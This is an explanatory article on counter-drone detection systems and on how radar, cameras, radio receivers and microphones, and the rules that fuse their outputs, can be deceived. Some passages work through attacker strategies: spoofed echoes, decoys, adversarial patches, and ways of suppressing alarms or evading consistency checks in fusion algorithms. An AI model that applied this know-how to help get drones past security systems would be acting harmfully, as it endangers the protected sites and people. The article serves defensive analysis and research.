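# Deception of drone detection systems and the robustness of AI-based sensor fusion

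## How drones are detected and how detectors are deceived

A counter-drone system detects, classifies and tracks small unmanned aircraft, and sometimes stops them. Airports, prisons, stadiums, power plants and armies use these systems because a cheap drone can carry a camera, contraband or explosives over a fence, and because even a suspected drone can cause expensive disruption. Reports of drones near the runway at London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018 disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, according to *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020).

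Most drone detection systems combine some of four sensors: radar, cameras, radio receivers and microphones. Software, increasingly a neural network, uses their output to classify an object as a drone or something else. An attacker can try to interfere at any point in this process, either to get a drone past the system or to waste the defender's time. The usual countermeasure is sensor fusion, which combines the data or classifications from several sensors into one estimate, on the assumption that a trick that works on radar will rarely work on a microphone too. Whether that is true depends on how each sensor works and how the system combines them.

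### What each sensor measures

A radar transmits radio waves and receives their echoes. The delay $t$ of an echo gives the range, $R = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 10 microseconds comes from 1.5 kilometres away. Motion toward or away from the radar at speed $v$ shifts the echo's frequency by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. This Doppler shift is about 1,600 hertz for a drone approaching a 24-gigahertz radar at 10 metres a second. Sideways motion and hovering produce no shift. Many radars discard echoes without a Doppler shift because trees and buildings produce so many of them, and they can discard a hovering drone's echo as well. *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists drones that hover or only move vertically among the difficult cases for radar.

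The strength of the echo depends on the radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar and is stated as an area. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) gives 0.02 square metres for a common quadcopter and notes that birds in flight have similar values. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection* points out that the cross-section also varies considerably with the angle of view. Received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so cutting the cross-section to a sixteenth only halves the range at which the radar detects the drone.

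Size and speed do not distinguish drones from birds, so radar engineers look at moving parts. A propeller blade sweeps toward the radar and away about a hundred times a second, which spreads a faint part of the echo over frequencies on both sides of the body's Doppler shift. This spread is the drone's micro-Doppler signature. For a blade of length $L$ that turns $\Omega$ times a second, viewed level with the rotor, the largest shift is $4\pi L\Omega/\lambda$, or roughly 13 kilohertz for a 13-centimetre blade turning at that rate and observed at 24 gigahertz.

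Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, recorded three drones and four trained birds of prey with two radars. The drones produced a broad spread of Doppler shifts, while the birds produced slow pulses at four to six wingbeats a second. However, the birds showed no wingbeats while gliding, and the propeller echoes were 20 to 40 decibels (100 to 10,000 times) weaker than the echo of the drone's body. By the fourth-power law, a radar that can just detect the body at a given distance would detect the blades only at a third to a tenth of that distance. All the flights took place within about 170 metres. Farther away, a drone may therefore look to a classifier much like a gliding bird, even when nobody is attempting deception.

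Cameras supply the detail that radar lacks. Their images are usually analyzed by an object detector, a neural network that marks regions of an image and scores what they contain. *Advance and Refinement* (Semenyuk, Kurmashev and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built on YOLOv5, a widely used model. It divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, computes candidate boxes and the probability that a box holds a given kind of object. The system reports a drone when the score passes a threshold.

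Visible-light cameras need daylight and clear air. Thermal cameras do better because a flying drone at 20 to 80 °C stands out against a clear sky at −40 °C or below, although fog, rain and low cloud reduce this advantage. These temperatures come from *Methods for Assessing the Effectiveness of Modern Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by Brewczyński, Życzkowski and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 260 products for the European project COURAGEOUS. Neither kind of camera measures distance, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. Software can only infer the distance by assuming the object's size.

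The worse limitation is field of view. Brewczyński and colleagues calculate that a camera must narrow its view to under three degrees to pick out a 30-centimetre drone at 2 kilometres. At that distance the picture covers about 100 metres of sky, and the camera would need some 120 pictures to cover the horizon once. Cameras are therefore mostly pointed at what another sensor has already found, to confirm it.

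Radio receivers pick up the drone's own transmissions. Most drones keep at least one link to a controller, for commands or video. A receiver compares the signal with a library of known types, and several antennas together can locate its source. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* describes this as the analysis of how a signal is transmitted, not of its content. Some receivers also decode the position that the drone reports, which is a claim by the sender and not a measurement like a bearing to the transmitter. Remote ID, a broadcast in which a drone announces its identity and position, makes this decoding easy for anyone with a suitable receiver. *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public Gatherings*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends such receivers to operators of critical sites.

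Radio detection cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route without transmitting, and it often misses one whose signal is not in the detector's library. Officials call both "dark" drones. Radar does not need the drone to transmit, so *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on using mobile-phone networks as radar, argues for pairing the two methods.

Microphones pick up propeller noise, which contains harmonics that birds do not produce. Microphones have a range of only 100 to 300 metres in ideal conditions, according to Brewczyński and colleagues, and less in wind or traffic. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds. Microphones are still useful because people and cameras are also poor at initial detection. *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, notes that observers will probably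 hear a small drone before they see it, and may then have trouble telling it from a bird or a windblown plastic bag.

### One drone, from first echo to the operator's screen

Suppose a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter rises from behind trees 1.5 kilometres from a power plant and flies towards it at 10 metres a second. It will arrive in two and a half minutes.

The first step is detection. *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing by a US Department of Homeland Security laboratory, defines this as a declaration that a drone or candidate target is present. The threshold for that declaration can be lowered to miss fewer drones, but this causes more false alarms, and some products report every bird.

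The system then groups detections over time into a track, which it attributes to one object. The software predicts where the object should be at the next scan and adds a new detection to the track if it falls close enough to the prediction. Tracking removes many false alarms because random clutter seldom forms a believable flight path. For the same reason, a forged target has to move like an aircraft.

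The system then classifies the track. One common method for radar converts the echo into a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time, and passes it to an image-recognition network trained to recognize the micro-Doppler patterns of drones. If a camera is available, the system turns it toward the track (slewing to cue), and an object detector scores the image. A radio receiver may add the drone's make and model. Fusion software combines these results, and the operator sees a dot with a tail on a map, a label and perhaps a live picture. If only a radio bearing exists, the screen may show only a line. The operator must still judge whether the drone is a threat, since the FAA notes that detection systems cannot determine intent.

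Each of these steps fails often, even when nobody interferes. DHS reports a test of a short-range radar that classified targets with a machine-learning model using micro-Doppler, speed and radar cross-section. The radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights. While the drone was in line of sight, the radar had a position for it 54% of the time. The median wait for a first fix was 31 seconds, during which the quadcopter described above would cover 310 metres. The radar classified or identified the drone correctly in 20 of 132 cases.

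Two more of the department's results show what a second sensor adds. A rotating radar detected the drone on 67 of 112 opportunities and its companion camera on 57. If the two had failed independently, at least one would have detected the drone about 80% of the time. But a camera aimed by the radar probably succeeds mostly where the radar already has, so it confirms detections but adds little coverage. In another test, a radio receiver held the drone's position for 37% of the time in line of sight, and the radar beside it did so for 5.9%. Against a drone that keeps radio silence, the receiver doesn't help, and the system has only the radar's 5.9%.

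Cueing also passes errors from one sensor to the next. The FAA warns that a bird or a passing airliner can draw a camera away from the real target, and an attacker could presumably do the same with a false radar echo.

### Three levels of fusion

*Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three points at which fusion can happen, based on what the system combines.

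Data-level fusion combines raw measurements, for example by overlaying a thermal image on a visible-light image pixel by pixel. It keeps the most information, but also the most noise.

Feature-level fusion reduces each sensor's data to a list of numbers that summarise its useful properties, then combines the lists inside a neural network. Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2025), in *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, built a system of this type from a small radar and a directional microphone. Separate networks summarised the radar data and the sound. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, combined the summaries to predict whether a drone was present and which of four drone models it was. On held-out samples from the same recording campaign, the fused network scored 100% on both tasks. The microphone alone scored 99.9% on detecting a drone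 and 84% on identifying the model. The radar alone scored 77% on detection and 16% on identification, which is worse than random guessing.

That perfect score therefore came mostly from the microphone. The team then added random noise to the recordings. At the highest noise level, the fused network still detected drones 94% of the time, against 78% for sound alone, but its accuracy in identifying the drone model fell to 39%. Fusion helped with detection but could not make up for the degraded audio in the harder task of identifying the model. Random noise is also a mild test, because an attacker can choose the most harmful disturbance.

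Decision-level fusion classifies each sensor's data separately and combines only the resulting decisions, by a vote or by a formula that weighs the evidence. Brewczyński and colleagues favour it because an existing standard, SAPIENT, lets sensors from different makers exchange short decisions instead of raw video. They add that a classifier much weaker than the others can make the combined result worse.

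The fusion level affects how a deception spreads. In a shared network, corrupted features from one sensor can change how the network weighs data from the others. If each sensor's data is classified separately, a deceived sensor contributes only one wrong vote, but the system discards details that might have exposed the deception, such as a radar speed that does not match the motion in the video. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reviewed whether combining several types of data, mainly images and text, makes models more resilient. Some studies found that it does, while others found that attacks on all inputs at once succeed, and NIST lists the question as an open challenge.

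### Forms of deception

Several different things go under the name of deception, and they call for different defences. It helps to ask where the falsehood enters.

In spoofing, the attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that the system accepts as real, such as a manufactured radar echo, a recorded propeller sound, or a Remote ID message for a drone that does not exist. A decoy is a real object built to be mistaken for a more important one. The radar measures its echo correctly, but the defender draws the wrong conclusion about what it is. Concealment means reducing or disguising the signals that would reveal a drone, most simply by flying in radio silence. Jamming overwhelms a sensor with interference so that it cannot measure. A jammed radar usually shows that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed one may appear to work normally.

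An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by optimisation, so that a neural network produces the wrong output. When the input is an image, a person typically still recognises the original object. NIST traces the method for neural networks to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's own gradients, which measure how each input value affects the output, to find such alterations. The physical version is the adversarial patch, a printed or thermal pattern that causes the same kind of error when it appears in a camera's view.

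Khomenko's *Russia Reportedly Deploys Bird-Like Spy Drones to Outsmart Detection* describes a crashed aircraft, apparently a Russian spy drone, with a beak-shaped nose, a feather-like tail and two propellers. The disguise is a form of concealment because it makes an important object look unimportant, the reverse of what a decoy does. It should work best against human observers and cameras. The propellers still produce a micro-Doppler signature, so a radar close enough to register the blades could provide evidence that the camera is wrong. Telegram channels claim that the drone is also hard to hear, but no measurements support this.

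A cheap foam drone carrying a radar reflector may look the same on radar as a spoofed echo of a large aircraft. A camera pointed at the reported position shows empty sky if the echo is spoofed and an aircraft if it comes from the foam drone. A consistency check, which tests whether sensors agree on position, motion and type as physics requires, could therefore expose the spoofed echo on position alone. The foam drone passes the position test, so only a judgement about its type can expose it. The Bebradron-M, a Ukrainian training drone described in Euromaidan Press' *Why does Ukraine need a Bebradron-M drone with no warhead* (2026), works on the same principle. Its maker offers a way to enlarge its radar signature so that crews can practise against several apparent targets.

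A decoy that carries a warhead is even harder to deal with, because identifying the aircraft as a decoy doesn't reveal what it carries. Russia's Gerbera began as a decoy. *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Ukrainian defence adviser described wreckage of one that appeared to have carried a smaller drone, though searchers did not find the smaller drone. A defender who ignored this aircraft because a classifier had correctly labelled it "Gerbera" would have made a mistake.

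Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes the reverse tactic, in which Russia fits real Shahed attack drones with mock air-to-air missiles. The same adviser said the mock missiles were meant to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and attract interceptors. Some earlier Shaheds had carried a real missile, so crews cannot safely assume that the next missile they see is fake.

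Paint and patches are another borderline case between concealment and adversarial examples. Grey paint that lowers a drone's contrast against the sky is concealment, since it hides the drone from both people and software. A conspicuous pattern is an adversarial example if it pushes the detector's score below its threshold while leaving the drone obvious to a person. Designing such a pattern usually requires a lot of knowledge about the detector, while using grey paint requires none.

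### What attackers want and what they know

An attacker may want to hide a drone, disguise it as something else, create a false target, or saturate the defence. The same technique can serve several of these aims. For example, forged Remote ID messages might give a hostile drone an authorised identity, put a nonexistent drone on the map, or fill the map with hundreds of them. Unlike the other aims, saturation does not require lasting deception. If each false target takes ten seconds of the operator's time or uses up one of the battery's interceptors, enough of them will exhaust the defence even if it eventually recognises every one as false.

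Defending against one of these aims makes the other easier to achieve. A system that requires several sensors to agree before it raises an alarm resists invented targets, but an attacker can hide a drone from it by defeating just one of them. A system that raises an alarm when any single sensor reports a drone is harder to hide from, but an attacker can create a false target by deceiving one sensor. Changing the number of sensors that must agree cannot remove both weaknesses, so a claim that fusion makes detection "robust" means little unless it specifies which aim the system is robust against.

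An attacker's knowledge of the target system matters most in attacks on neural networks. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Researchers study this case mainly to learn how much damage an attack could do and to test defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker without full knowledge can still build an adversarial example against a substitute model and try it on the real target, and NIST notes that such examples often transfer. A hostile state might also buy or capture the product itself. Radar decoys and radio silence don't require knowledge of the particular system, because they exploit physics common to all sensors of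 a given type.

Evidence on drone detection and deception comes from mathematical theory, experiments, field trials and war, and each source has its own limitations. Theorists can prove how many deceived sensors a fusion rule tolerates, but only under assumptions about how the other sensors fail. Those assumptions break easily, as when radar and camera share cueing. Laboratory and simulation studies can isolate the effect of one attack on one model, but they often alter recorded data directly, which is easier than making a pattern or false signal work despite distance, weather and a moving target.

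Field trials test detectors amid real clutter and at real distances. The COURAGEOUS project tested 24 systems in four countries with 46 drones and about 180 flights, and compared the systems' output with GPS trackers on the drones. However, the project was meant to validate a test method, and much of the source material is confidential. Manufacturers disclose so little about their classifiers that Brewczyński and colleagues suspect some of using "artificial intelligence" as a sales phrase. Only wartime reports cover determined attackers facing defenders with real stakes. Wreckage can show what the attacker sent but seldom what appeared on the defender's screen, and the governments on both sides have reasons to shape their accounts.

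## Theory of combining sensors when one is deceived

Suppose three sensors watch the same patch of sky. Each reports a drone with probability 0.9 when one is there and with probability 0.05 when the sky is empty, and each makes its errors independently of the others. Fusion software has to turn the three yes-or-no reports into one decision. The simplest method is to count, and to declare a drone when at least $K$ of the $N$ sensors report one. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, give the probability of such a declaration as

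$$Q=\sum_{i=K}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

Setting $p$ to 0.9 gives the system's detection probability, and setting it to 0.05 gives its false-alarm probability. For example, with $K=2$, exactly two sensors report a real drone with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and all three do so with probability 0.729, so the system's detection probability is 0.972.

Now let an attacker deceive one sensor, either by hiding a drone from it or by making it report a drone all the time.

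| Rule | Detection, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Detection, one sensor silenced | False alarms, one sensor always reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.999 | 0.143 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.00725 | 0.81 | 0.0975 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.000125 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Under the "all three" rule, an attacker who controls one sensor can raise the false-alarm probability only to 0.0025, which is lower than "two of three" achieves without an attack. But the same attacker can hide a drone with certainty. Under "any one", silencing one sensor barely lowers the chance of detection, but spoofing one can keep the alarm on permanently. With three sensors, the trade-off between resisting hidden drones and resisting fake ones is therefore steep.

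The "two of three" rule still works under both attacks, but less well. If the system makes a decision every ten seconds, false alarms go from one every 23 minutes to about one every 100 seconds, and the share of missed drones rises from 3% to 19%. A designer can ease the trade-off by using different rules for different actions, though each action still has the weakness of its rule. For example, the system might turn a camera when one sensor reports a drone, alert the operator when two do, and fire only when all three do.

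### Bayesian fusion

Counting treats a good sensor and a poor one alike. Bayesian fusion instead weights each report $r_i$ by how much likelier it is with a drone present than without one. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio has the convenient property that independent reports simply add up:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{drone}\mid r_1,\dots,r_N)}{P(\text{none}\mid r_1,\dots,r_N)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{drone})}{P(\text{none})}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{P(r_i\mid\text{drone})}{P(r_i\mid\text{none})}.$$

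A report from one of the three sensors is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely when a drone is present as when none is, so it adds ln 18 = 2.89 to the log-odds of a drone. Silence from a sensor adds ln(0.1/0.95) = −2.25. If a drone is present 1% of the time, the log-odds start at −4.60. Three reports raise them to 4.08, a 98% probability of a drone. Two reports and one silence bring them to −1.07, or 26%.

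For yes-or-no reports, engineers call this the Chair-Varshney rule. When all the sensors are equally good, it reduces to counting again, with $K$ determined by the prior probability and how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should wait for all three reports in this example, because two leave the probability at 26%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act above a probability of 1/11, so two reports are enough. Bayesian fusion doesn't remove the trade-off between vulnerability to hidden targets and vulnerability to invented ones, but it picks the best point on it.

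The sum also does not limit how much one sensor can contribute. If an adversarial pattern makes the camera's neural network return a score that the fusion software treats as a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the probability of a drone comes out at 53% even when the other two sensors detect nothing. The same error in the other direction does more harm. Correct detections by the other two sensors would give a probability of 77% on their own, but a camera likelihood ratio of 1/10,000 reduces it to 0.03%.

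One defence is to include the chance of deception in the likelihoods. If there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that an attacker controls a sensor and makes it report a drone whether or not one is there, then a report has at least probability $\varepsilon$ when no drone is present, and its likelihood ratio cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$. Allowing for a 1% chance of deception caps the ratio at 100 and cuts the probability of a drone given the camera's report from 53% to about 1%. An excellent sensor can then no longer raise the alarm alone, even when it is correct. Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also guesswork, since past experience is a poor guide to when an attacker will strike.

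The assumption that sensors err independently is the other weak point, because a radar that aims a camera passes its errors on to it. Suppose a bird that triggers the radar has a 50% chance of also fooling the camera. Both sensors then falsely report a drone with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times the probability if their errors were independent. Software that assumes independence computes a 77% probability of a drone from the two reports, but the correct figure is about 25%. If the camera's overall error rate stays at 0.05, the false-alarm probability of a "two of three" rule also rises almost fourfold, to 0.0275, even without an attacker. Agreement between the two sensors cannot distinguish a drone from an object that always deceives both.

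### Evidence theory and conflicting sensors

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is no evidence. Evidential fusion distinguishes these cases. Each sensor supplies a belief $b_D$ that a drone is present, a belief $b_N$ that none is, and an uncertainty $u$ for what its data cannot settle. These three values add up to 1. In an evidential neural network, the last layer outputs non-negative amounts of evidence $e_D$ and $e_N$. The software then computes $b_D=e_D/S$, $b_N=e_N/S$ and $u=2/S$, where $S=e_D+e_N+2$. Eighteen units of evidence for a drone and none against it give a belief $b_D$ of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1.

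The Dempster-Shafer rule combines two sensors by multiplying their beliefs and uncertainties, discarding the combinations that contradict each other, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, apply it to drone detectors in this form:

$$C=b_D^{(1)}b_N^{(2)}+b_N^{(1)}b_D^{(2)},\quad \hat b_D=\frac{b_D^{(1)}b_D^{(2)}+b_D^{(1)}u^{(2)}+u^{(1)}b_D^{(2)}}{1-C},\quad \hat u=\frac{u^{(1)}u^{(2)}}{1-C}.$$

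Here $C$ measures the conflict. If both sensors put 0.9 on "drone" with an uncertainty of 0.1, there is no conflict, and the fused belief rises to 0.99. If one sensor instead puts 0.9 on "no drone", with the same uncertainty, the conflict is 0.81, which leaves 0.19 to divide by. Each fused belief is then 0.09/0.19 = 0.474. The fused uncertainty is 0.01/0.19 = 0.053, about half of what either sensor had, even though the sensors contradict each other.

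Software that checks the balance between the beliefs can still catch the problem, because they are evenly split, but software that calls the operator only when $\hat u$ is high will miss it. Golovchits and colleagues have their system fall back on the most certain sensor's result when conflict is extreme. This avoids dividing by almost zero, but it helps an attacker who can make one sensor report extremely high certainty.

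Lotfi Zadeh raised a famous objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. The rule returns a tumour with certainty, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has excluded. *Zadeh Example*, a documentation page for a statistics package, recounts R. Haenni's 2005 reply that the modelling was more to blame than the rule. His reply has some merit. If each doctor lowers the favoured diagnosis to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 as uncertainty, the fused belief in a tumour drops from 1 to 0.015. However, the uncertainty also drops, from 0.01 to 0.005, so the fused result still hides the doctors' disagreement.

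Other rules treat the same conflict very differently:

| Rule | Belief in "drone" | Belief in "no drone" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| Averaging | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| Discounting, then averaging | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.829 |
| Yager | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.820 |

Averaging takes the mean of the sensors' evidence. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* that the resulting uncertainty is the harmonic mean of the individual uncertainties. Two confident sensors therefore produce a confident result even when they disagree. Averaging in pairs is also flawed because the last sensor gets half the total weight. In one of their examples, three sensors supply 3, 5 and 10 units of evidence, and averaging in pairs gives 7 or 5.25 depending on the order, while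 averaging all three at once gives 6.

Their remedy is to discount conflicting beliefs before averaging them. A reliability factor $\eta$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each belief to $\eta b$ and raises the uncertainty to $1-\eta+\eta u$. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) adapts the method to a visible-light and a thermal camera, with $\eta=(1-C^{\lambda})^{1/\lambda}$. The table uses $\lambda=1$, so $\eta$ is 0.19. With larger values of $\lambda$, mild conflict shrinks the beliefs less. Yager's rule gets a similar result more directly by moving the whole conflict $C$ into the uncertainty. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) points out that Dubois and Prade's rule is the same as Yager's for a two-way question such as "drone or no drone".

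With only two sensors, no rule can determine which one is wrong. With three or more, Bezirganyan and colleagues discount each sensor more heavily the more sensors it contradicts. This works when one of three sensors is deceived, but if two are deceived in the same way, the correct one is discounted most.

High uncertainty is useful only if the system responds to it sensibly. The detector built by Suttorp and colleagues reports a drone only if its belief that a drone is present exceeds its belief that none is, and its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it reports that no target is there. An attacker could therefore hide a drone by making one camera confidently wrong, since the resulting conflict would raise the uncertainty and suppress the report. For security work, it would be safer to alert someone when the conflict is strong.

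In this method, a camera that detects nothing contributes an uncertainty of 1 and no belief in either direction, so it cannot override the other camera's detection. If one camera assigns a belief of 0.9 to "drone" and the other detects nothing, averaging still leaves a belief of 0.82. This makes it harder to hide a drone, but the method has the same weakness as the "any one" rule, because one spoofed sensor can raise an alarm even when the others detect nothing.

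Evidence theory also has an independence problem. Dempster's rule raised the belief to 0.99 when two sensors agreed, which is right only if their evidence is distinct. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) offers a "cautious" rule for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. Under this rule, combining a piece of evidence with itself leaves it unchanged, so a bird that fools two sensors in the same way is not counted twice. Suttorp and colleagues chose averaging over Dempster's rule because both of their cameras view the same scene. On recorded drone data, neither they nor Golovchits and colleagues found that the more elaborate rules beat plain averaging.

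### How many deceived sensors a system can tolerate

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including the most damaging one. The term comes from a thought experiment in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Kailkhura and colleagues apply the idea to yes-or-no sensors. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the sensors is compromised and each of these sends the opposite of what it has measured. A randomly chosen report is then more likely with a drone present than without one by

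$$(P_d-P_f)(1-2\alpha),$$

where $P_d$ and $P_f$ are the detection and false-alarm probabilities of a single sensor. For the sensors in the earlier example, this difference is 0.85 with no attack and 0.28 when a third of them are compromised. At one half it is zero. The reports then look the same whether or not a drone is there, and no fusion rule can do better than ignore them.

This is why a majority of the sensors must be honest, meaning that no attacker controls them. Fusion becomes useless at this bound, but attackers can do serious harm with fewer compromised sensors. Large networks can still reach reliable decisions with somewhat less than half their sensors compromised, but a drone detection system may have only three or four sensors. One inverted sensor among three reduces the detection probability of the "two of three" rule from 0.972 to 0.83 and raises its false-alarm probability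 from 0.00725 to 0.093.

The proof also assumes that all sensors are equally good and make independent errors, but real systems seldom meet either condition. The proof is too pessimistic in one respect, because an attacker who spoofs a radar from outside rarely gains full control over its output.

Knowing which sensors are compromised would help a great deal. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) notes that the Chair-Varshney rule needs this information, along with how often those sensors invert their reports. A defender seldom has it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) reviews a substitute method, which counts how often each sensor disagrees with the fused decision and excludes those that disagree most. Under the "two of three" rule, when no drone is present, a sensor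 that always reports one disagrees with the decision 90% of the time, against 5% for an uncompromised sensor, so the software would identify it within a few decisions. But an attacker who deceives a sensor only once, in the two minutes when the drone arrives, leaves no earlier pattern of disagreement to detect.

Positions need different treatment because an attacker can make a false reading as large as they like. If four sensors put a drone at 1,500 metres and a deceived fifth puts it at 6,500, the average is 2,500. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) shows that plain averaging has no error bound for this reason. It also describes a stricter limit for when several computers must agree without a trusted centre. A faulty participant can then send different data to each computer, and agreement is guaranteed only if fewer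 than a third of the inputs are faulty. This case matters for a network of command posts that each fuse the data themselves.

When most sensors are unattacked, software can search for a group whose measurements are consistent with each other. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) simulated five sensors and fed random false signals into two of them. The software ran an estimator on each of the ten possible groups of three and tested whether the group's data was consistent with the resulting estimate. Only the group of unattacked sensors passed. Random signals are easy to detect, though, and a coordinated pair of false measurements would be a harder test.

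### Interval fusion

Another approach represents each sensor's reading as a range of possible values instead of a single one. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, assumes that every correct sensor's interval contains the true value and that at most $f$ of the $n$ sensors are wrong. The true value must then lie in at least $n-f$ intervals. His algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least $n-f$ intervals and returns the interval between them.

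Suppose a drone is 1,500 metres away. A radar gives an interval of 1,480 to 1,520 metres, and two pairs of cameras, which triangulate the distance, give 1,400 to 1,600 and 1,450 to 1,700. An attacker deceives a group of radio receivers into giving 1,515 to 1,900. With $n=4$ and $f=1$, the algorithm looks for values that at least three intervals share and returns 1,480 to 1,600. The attacker has tripled the width of the result, from 40 metres to 120, but the true distance is still inside it. A false interval around 3,000 metres would have overlapped none of the others, so the result would have stayed at 1,480 to 1,520 and the receivers would have been identified as wrong. To avoid detection, the attacker therefore has to keep the false interval close to the true distance.

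The guarantee depends on how many sensors are wrong:

- If fewer than a third are wrong, the result is never wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
- Between a third and a half, it may be as wide as a deceived sensor's interval.
- From one half upward, it can be arbitrarily wide.

Tolerating one deceived sensor thus takes four sensors, or three if the software can reject an implausibly wide interval. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirms with a computer-checked proof that the interval always contains the correct value under the stated assumptions. Rushby still prefers an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings can make the output of Marzullo's algorithm jump. In the example, moving the lower end of the false interval from 1,600 to 1,601 metres would shrink the result by 80 metres.

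Aiming a camera requires a single point rather than an interval. The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm keeps each stretch that at least $n-f$ intervals share and averages the midpoints, giving more weight to stretches that more sensors support. In the example, it gives 1,524 metres, while the midpoint of the whole interval is 1,540 metres. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, simulated ten sensors and found that both algorithms perform well as long as no more than a third are faulty. However, the faulty sensors in the simulation returned values unrelated to the target, and an attacker would choose more damaging values.

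Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who chooses the false intervals and must remain undetected. They prove that in the worst case the attacker gains nothing from compromising the least precise sensors and may gain the most from compromising the most precise ones, so designers should protect the most precise sensors first. In the example, if the radio receivers correctly gave 1,380 to 1,650 metres and the attacker instead moved the interval of the more precise radar to 1,590 to 1,630 metres, the result would be 180 metres wide.

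Ivanov and colleagues also recommend that sensors transmit in order of precision, the most precise first. An attacker who controls a precise sensor then has to send its false data before seeing the less precise measurements that follow. This probably helps less against drones, because an attacker flying the drone already knows where it is, and so roughly what the honest sensors will measure. Their other improvement, carrying past measurements forward with a model of the motion, never widens the interval.

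Interval fusion needs strong assumptions. If each honest interval contains the true value 95% of the time, all three honest intervals contain it only 86% of the time. In the other 14%, an attack on the fourth sensor leaves more than one sensor wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds. The intervals must also describe the same quantity and the same object. A single camera measures direction but not distance, and a false echo next to a real drone may cause the software to fuse measurements of two different things.

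### Testing a measurement against the track

The prediction that a tracker makes for every scan can also serve as a test for deception. Most textbook trackers use a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate $\hat x$ of the target's position and speed. At every scan it predicts the next state from a model of the motion, $\hat x_{k|k-1}=A\hat x_{k-1}$, and compares the measurement $y_k$ with what that state implies:

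$$r_k=y_k-C\hat x_{k|k-1},\qquad \hat x_k=\hat x_{k|k-1}+K_k r_k.$$

In these equations $C$ converts a state into an expected measurement and no longer stands for conflict. The gain $K_k$ determines how far the new measurement moves the estimate. *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) sets out the property that makes a test possible. Without an attack, and if the model is right, the prediction errors $r_k$ average zero, follow a bell curve with a known covariance $\Sigma$, and are independent from one scan to the next. The usual test raises an alarm when

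$$g_k=r_k^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}r_k$$

exceeds a threshold. For a single quantity such as range, $g_k$ is the squared prediction error measured in standard deviations.

The defender sets the threshold according to the rate of false alarms they can accept. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) explains that noise can be arbitrarily large, so any finite threshold will sometimes reject a genuine measurement. If the defender accepts a 1% rate and the range errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the test passes everything within 26 metres of the prediction. A false echo 500 metres from the prediction fails, and the tracker treats it as a separate object.

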